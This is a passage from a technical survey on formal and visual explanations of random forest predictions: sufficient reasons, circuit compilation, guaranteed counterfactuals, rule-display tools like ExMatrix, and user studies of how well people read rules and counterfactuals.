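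The guarantee also covers only the predicted class, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out for boosted trees, so the vote can change within the box. All three trees approve X, but only two approve an applicant in the same guaranteed box with an income of 48 and a debt of 30.

### Circuits for all reasons at once

*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, by Ji and Darwiche, translates the whole forest once into a logical formula for each class, which avoids running a solver for each applicant. In the loan forest, the formula for approval simplifies to "income above 60, or income above 45 and debt at most 35, or income above 38 and debt at most 25".

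The translation counts votes with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of small units that each take two values and output the larger and the smaller. For yes-or-no votes, the larger output is yes if at least one input is yes, and the smaller is yes only if both are. With three trees, the second sorted output is therefore yes exactly when at least two trees vote yes.

After some further processing, the formula yields a "complete reason" for each instance, which contains all its sufficient reasons. For the accepted orchid, the complete reason is "way of growing, and either fragrance or both leaves and flower size". The complete reason also gives the smallest number of features that can flip the decision. Each feature counts as 1. An "and" takes the smaller of its parts' counts, because the whole fails if either part fails. An "or" adds the counts, because the whole fails only if both parts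 fail. "Leaves and flower size" therefore counts as 1, the "or" as 1 + 1 = 2, and the whole as min(1, 2) = 1. So changing the way of growing is enough to make the forest reject the orchid.

Ji and Darwiche tested 19 datasets, using forests of 9 to 100 trees of depth at most 4. On every dataset, fewer than two features on average had to change to flip a decision. Preparing a formula took from half a second to 53 minutes per class, and the slowest case was a forest of only 25 trees. Once the formulas were ready, listing all the sufficient reasons for an instance took about three seconds or less on average for 17 of the datasets.

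### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

An ordinary counterfactual is a single point, so an applicant who makes the recommended change may still be denied if something else has changed in the meantime. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes conjunctive counterfactuals, which guarantee the new prediction over a region. A conjunctive counterfactual specifies which features to change, their new values, and which features must keep their current values. All other features can take any value.

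For example, the forest denies an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 40. One conjunctive counterfactual is to raise the income to 65, where the forest approves the applicant regardless of debt. Another is to cut the debt to 30 and keep the income at 50. Both change one feature, but the higher income is safer for an applicant whose debt is likely to grow.

The method first finds a minimal set of features that can change the prediction, together with a point where the prediction does change. It then finds a sufficient reason for the new prediction at that point, one that includes all the changed features. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that such a reason always exists. The unchanged features in it must stay fixed.

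They tested the method on boosted trees and neural networks, with 3,755 predictions for each. For boosted trees, an explanation took 2.1 seconds on average. It changed about two features and held about eight fixed, and on average 58% of the features were free. When Ignatiev and colleagues computed an ordinary sufficient reason for each point from DiCE, it left out at least one of the recommended changes in 22.6% of cases, so a reader might conclude that the change was unnecessary. They didn't test random forests, but both stages use the kinds of solver checks that already work for forests.

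### Several answers to one question

These methods rarely give a unique answer, which is the most obvious objection to them. In Ji and Darwiche's experiments, decisions by a 16-tree forest on radar data with 34 features had an average of 761 sufficient reasons each. A bank with that many reasons to choose from could show one that leaves out an embarrassing feature.

Which box is largest depends on how size is measured. The 2025 work also allows measuring each interval by the share of the training data in it. Suppose 60% of past applicants had incomes above 45 and 80% above 38, while 75% had debts of at most 35 and 70% had debts of at most 25. X's boxes then score 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 and 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, so the box that was smaller by range is now larger. Multiplying the shares ignores any connection between income and debt, so these scores may not match the actual proportions of applicants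 in the boxes.

Another way to avoid choosing one sufficient reason arbitrarily is to summarise them all. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a score for each feature, the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. The accepted orchid's way of growing scores 1, and its other three features score 0.5 each. But this method requires a full list of the reasons, and its scores, like other feature scores, contain no thresholds.

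### Impossible applicants

A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of values, including ones that no real person could have. Suppose another rule prevents anyone with an income of 60 or less from having a debt above 35. X's income of 48 would then be enough to guarantee approval, because Trees A and C approve everyone with that income and a debt of at most 35. If the solver isn't given this rule, it returns an impossible applicant as a counterexample, so the explanation includes debt unnecessarily.

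The fix is to add the constraint to the statements given to the solver, in this case "if debt is above 35, income is above 60". Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring constraints can also greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. They find and discard redundant explanations by comparing the sets of instances that each one covers. Their definitions work with the whole feature space or with a sample such as a dataset. With a sample, the constraints don't have to be written down, but the guarantee covers only the cases in the sample. If a constraint is false, the guarantee also doesn't hold for anyone who breaks it.

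### Long explanations and probabilistic ones

On the German credit data, a sufficient reason contains about 12 of the 21 features, which is a lot for a customer to read. Probabilistic explanations are shorter because they allow exceptions. A set of features qualifies if at least a chosen proportion of the inputs with the same values for those features get the same prediction.

If X's debt is fixed at 20, the forest approves X at 62% of possible incomes, so debt alone explains the approval if the required proportion is 60%. But the 62% treats every income from 0 to 100 as equally likely, and X would not learn from this explanation that an income of 30 would lead to a denial.

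These explanations are also harder to compute, because adding a feature can lower the proportion. The loan forest approves 47% of its feature space when nothing is fixed, but only 35% when income is fixed at 48. A program that drops features one at a time can therefore miss a shorter explanation reachable only by dropping two at once. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva accept sets from which no single feature can be dropped, and they estimate the proportions by sampling or approximate counting. In earlier experiments on decision trees, 99.8% of such sets were truly minimal. For one type of neural network, their explanations were a third to two thirds shorter than sufficient reasons.

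### Large and deep forests

All the experiments on forests limited tree depth to 10 or less, whereas scikit-learn sets no limit by default. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that solver methods often fail to scale as forests gain more and deeper trees, and they turned to sets of weighted rules as a simpler kind of model to explain.

A bank that has already trained a deep forest can still get a guarantee. If the solver runs out of time while checking whether a feature can be dropped, the program can keep the feature. The explanation is still correct, though it may be longer than necessary. Similarly, the program can leave an interval as it is if a widening check times out. The search for the largest box has no such fallback, because every box it proposes before the last one contains a counterexample. Majority reasons need no solver, so for very large forests they are probably the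 most practical way to get a guarantee under hard voting.

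## Displays of active rules and how well people read them

A hundred or more active rules are hard to compare as lines of text, so ExMatrix draws them as a grid. In the thesis, Popolin Neto describes one grid for the active rules and another for the smallest changes, and tests how well people read them.

### The grid of used rules

The first grid has a row for each active rule and a column for each feature that any of these rules tests. The width of a cell represents the feature's range in the training data. A bar covers the part of that range the rule allows, in the colour of the class the rule predicts. A blank cell means the rule doesn't test the feature. A dashed line down each column marks the instance's value, so a reader can see how close the value is to the end of each bar.

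Other columns give each rule's coverage and certainty, and one shows a running total of the vote. Assuming pure leaves and listing the approving rules first, the grid for Applicant Z, who has an income of 48 and a debt of 30, would contain the following.

| Row | Income bar | Debt bar | Output | Vote for approval so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree C | 45 to 100 | blank | approve | 100% |
| Tree A | 38 to 100 | 0 to 35 | approve | 100% |
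| Tree B | 0 to 60 | 25 to 100 | deny | 67% |

A black line in the running total marks the row from which the leading class no longer changes. Here that is the first row, because approval leads throughout. If Tree B were at the top, the totals would be 0%, 50% and 67%, and the line would move to the last row. The line's position therefore depends on how the user sorts the rows, and it doesn't mark a quorum, since one approving tree out of three isn't a majority.

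In Popolin Neto's credit example, the order of the rules affects a conclusion the bank manager draws. The manager sees a few denying rules with high certainty decide the outcome, even after all the approving rules have been counted, and takes this as a sign of their strong influence. But when all the approving rules are counted first, only a denying rule can decide the outcome, and a different order among the denying rules could make other ones decisive.

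Coverage can be more informative. For one iris flower, three rules give a 72% probability of versicolor and 28% of virginica, and most of the virginica share comes from the rule with the lowest coverage. A reader might reasonably trust that rule less, although the forest weights all three equally.

### The grid of smallest changes

The companion grid also has one row per tree, but each row shows the nearest rule with a different output, which ExMatrix finds with its range-normalised formula. Here the bars show changes to the instance. A green bar means the value has to rise, a purple bar means it has to fall, and a longer bar means a larger change. An extra column gives the class the tree currently predicts.

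For Applicant X, the top row has a short purple bar under income (Tree C, a fall of 0.03). The rows below have a green bar under debt (Tree B, a rise of 0.05) and a longer purple bar under income (Tree A, a fall of 0.10). All three changes lead to a denial. The green bar could mislead a customer because it shows the extra debt that would change Tree B's vote to denial. A reader has to combine the colour of the bar with the class of the new rule to tell which way a change pushes the vote.

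### A misclassified breast cancer patient

Popolin Neto demonstrates both grids on the breast cancer forest, which has 128 trees and 3,278 rules, 128 of them active for any one patient. The data contain 30 cell measurements per patient, from 357 patients with benign tumours and 212 with malignant ones. The forest misclassified one of about 171 test patients, giving a 55% probability that a malignant tumour was benign.

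Nearly all the leaves are pure, so 55% means that about 70 of the 128 trees voted benign. Seven or eight of them would have to switch to reverse the result.

In the grid of used rules, the benign and malignant bars overlap for most features. This isn't very informative, because every active rule's interval contains the patient's value, so any two bars in the same column must overlap at the dashed line. The useful difference is in which features the rules test. Benign rules often test six features that malignant rules seldom test, including two labeled "concave std" and "fractal dimension std" in the dataset. These features aren't necessarily the reasons for the benign prediction, because a path can contain a condition that its output doesn't depend on, like the debt condition in Tree B's rule for Applicant Y.

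In the grid of smallest changes, many of the rows that would switch to malignant have green bars under "concave mean" and "perimeter worst". Popolin Neto concludes that higher values of these two measurements might tie or reverse the vote, and that lower values of "area worst" and "concavity mean" would strengthen the benign prediction. The grid doesn't show whether any one set of changes would switch seven or eight trees at once. In the credit example, the manager checked this by running the forest on the changed application, but Popolin Neto reports no such check for this patient.

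### The ExMatrix user study

Thirteen people aged 24 to 36, all with a background in machine learning, took part in the user study. After watching video tutorials on random forests and ExMatrix, they answered four multiple-choice questions about the breast cancer displays. Popolin Neto replaced the feature names with numbers and the class names with letters so that medical knowledge wouldn't help.

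| Display | What participants had to find | Options | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview of the whole forest | How high and low values relate to the classes | 3 | 10 of 13 (76.9%) | 4.3 |
| Used rules | The feature most closely tied to the predicted class | 4 | 10 of 13 (76.9%) | 3.3 |
| Smallest changes | Two features whose changes could support the prediction | 4 | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 3.3 |
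| Smallest changes | Two features whose changes could reverse the prediction | 4 | 6 of 13 (46.2%) | 3.3 |

Thirteen people guessing at random would get six or more correct answers to the last question about 8% of the time, so that result is weak evidence that participants could read the grid for this purpose. On each of the other questions, random guessing would match the participants' result less than 1% of the time.

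Popolin Neto's explanation is that the grid of smallest changes requires a good knowledge of how trees vote, and only about 30% of the participants were experts on random forests. The thesis therefore recommends this grid for experts. It also suggests that the grid covers too many questions at once, namely what would happen if a value changed, how to get a different prediction and how to keep the current one. Separate displays might work better.

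Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test either. The thesis doesn't compare the experts' scores with the other participants', and with about four experts such a comparison would show little. The task may also be part of the problem, since participants had to pick out the rows for one class and then judge which columns had the most green or purple.

With only 13 participants, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 71% for the last question and from 50% to 92% for the first two, so some of the drop may be chance. The study didn't test any other display of the same information, so the scores can't show whether ExMatrix is better than a plain table of rules or a set of tree diagrams. They do show that people with a technical background can learn to read the overview and the used rules from a short tutorial. However, more than half of the participants got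 the last question, about the smallest changes, wrong, and bank customers would probably do worse.

### Other displays

ExMatrix borrowed some of its design goals from *iForest* (2018), a system that summarises the decision paths behind a forest's predictions. The *iForest* developers evaluated their system with two usage scenarios and a qualitative user study. Mazumdar, Popolin Neto and Paulovich (2021) argue in *Random Forest Similarity Maps* that both ExMatrix and *iForest* explain a single prediction without the context of the whole forest. A reader who sees only the active rules can't judge whether their coverage is high or low compared with the forest's other rules. Two of the three also developed ExMatrix, so they are partly criticising their own work. Their tool, RFMap, draws two-dimensional maps that place similar instances or rules close together, and it keeps the rest of the forest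 in view while the user examines one instance. They illustrate it with two scenarios.

*RuleExplorer* has no separate view for a single instance. It starts with 80 representative rules from the whole forest, and the user zooms in on groups of rules or filters them by feature values. On six datasets, the 80 rules gave the same prediction as the forest for 84% to 97% of test instances. One expert the developers interviewed asked to see how changing a rule's conditions would affect the output, which the tool doesn't show.

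Its main benefit for a single prediction is that it exposes bad rules. The developers score each rule by how far its output differs from the usual output for similar conditions. In a credit card forest with 7,085 rules, the highest-scoring rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants with low to medium incomes. It covered one training applicant, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience, whose approval was a labelling error. If this rule were active for a new applicant, one tree would vote for approval because of a single mislabelled row.

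After a bank account manager and a data scientist corrected such errors and added training data, the forest's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.6%. However, most of the test cases were synthetic, and the manager had helped label them. The developers also ran a case study on stock trading and interviewed six experts, but left a comparison with other tools for later.

In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) group similar trees and draw one chart of rules per group. Each column of the chart combines similar rules, and darker shading marks the parts of a feature's range that more of the rules allow. To examine one instance, the user filters by its feature values, which hides all but the active rules.

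Sondag and colleagues did this for one piece of glass in a dataset with six types of glass and nine features. Most trees used a very similar rule, with narrow ranges for sodium, barium and iron, and they concluded that the classification was quite sensitive to these values. Narrow ranges mean that a small change in these values would make other rules active, but the classification might not change.

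Two experts tried the system while thinking aloud, and gave it 70 and 82.5 on a standard usability scale whose average is 68. None of their six tasks involved explaining the prediction for a particular instance. Sondag and colleagues acknowledge that the system lacks a view built for such explanations and makes it hard to compare active rules in different groups.

*BellatrExplorer* (D'hondt and Vens, 2025) presents a dashboard for machine learning engineers to explore a single prediction. Each feature has a slider, and the shading behind it shows how the forest's output would change as the slider moves. Another panel draws the instance's path through each tree as a line that starts at the tree's average output and shifts with each split until it reaches the leaf. The last panel shows the one to three rules that Bellatrex selects to represent the forest.

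Users can answer the question that participants found hardest in the ExMatrix study with the sliders, because the sliders use the output of the whole forest. But the shading covers one feature at a time, so for X it would miss the smallest change that leads to a denial, a lower income combined with a higher debt. A user could still find that change by moving the income slider first and then looking at debt. D'hondt and Vens have not yet tested the dashboard with users.

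### Experiments on reading rules and counterfactuals

Larger experiments have used much simpler explanations than a forest's full list of active rules. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, recruited 340 people online to work out how a small neural network classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. One group saw rules as a single decision tree with two or three levels of tests. Another saw weights, which are multiplied by the attribute values and summed, and a third saw a mixture of rules and weights. Each person predicted the network's output in 40 trials and then, in 40 more, tried to change it by altering one attribute. The explanation was visible in only some of the trials.

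People who could see the rules predicted the network's output correctly in 78.7% of trials for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. Guessing would give 50%. The tree agreed with the network in 90% of the trials, so someone who followed it perfectly would have scored about 90%. People therefore made a fair number of mistakes even though the tree had at most eight leaves. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and were excluded, so people who hadn't been screened would probably have made more mistakes.

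Without the rules in view, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both datasets. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view, scoring 72.3% from memory on the wine data. But weights weren't always better. On the mushroom data, where the relationships are less linear, people scored only 65.6% with the weights in view.

Changing the network's output was much harder. On wine, people with rules succeeded in 26.8% of trials, compared with 43.6% for people with weights. On mushrooms, there was no significant difference. In an earlier session with 24 students, Rawshan and colleagues saw that many students using rules for this task picked the first or last test on the path and moved the attribute across its threshold. In the main experiment, people with rules made more cautious changes than the others.

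A cautious change often failed because the tree only imitated the network, and its thresholds did not exactly match the points where the network's output changed. The thresholds in a forest's active rule are exact for the tree the rule comes from, but crossing one changes at most that tree's vote. A customer who follows a single active rule could therefore still fail to change the forest's prediction.

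Many methods for shortening a list of active rules produce approximations, so it matters how much error readers can tolerate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct the explanations of an AI system were. After working with them, 14 participants could state the system's decision rule when the explanations were 100% correct, 17 when they were 85% correct, four at 70%, and two at 55%. Small errors may therefore do little harm to understanding, while larger ones may do a lot. However, these explanations were heatmaps over time series, and readers may respond differently to if-then rules.

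People can perform better with explanations they like less. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared feature importance scores, rules and counterfactuals for software that forecasts the outcome of a business process. Counterfactuals improved people's performance, but people found them less satisfying and less simple. Rules offered a better balance of satisfaction and simplicity. None of the three styles significantly affected people's confidence in their decisions.

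*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment on loan decisions, which is closer to the bank's situation. Participants who saw counterfactuals reported a poorer understanding of the explanations than those who saw feature-based ones. Twelve participants found rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that they lacked reasoning. One wrote that "Some rules had more information than others", which made the choices slightly harder. The missing reasoning would be hard to supply for a forest because its thresholds depend on which applicants happened to be in the training data.

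*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) also collected ratings. Each of 167 people judged 12 counterfactuals from a pool of 85, answering questions such as whether the explanation was satisfying. Each counterfactual was a table that showed the original case beside the changed one and highlighted the differences. This format is much simpler than a grid of smallest changes. The ratings don't show whether someone could act on the advice.

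*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, warns that user studies of explanations often give inconsistent results. It also describes evidence that rules are persuasive and often make people rely more on an AI system's predictions, even wrong ones. This is a particular concern in cases like that of the misclassified cancer patient, where a doctor who saw only the 70 or so benign rules, or a short summary of them, would have little reason to doubt the prediction. The full grid also contains nearly 60 rules that correctly predict a malignant tumour.
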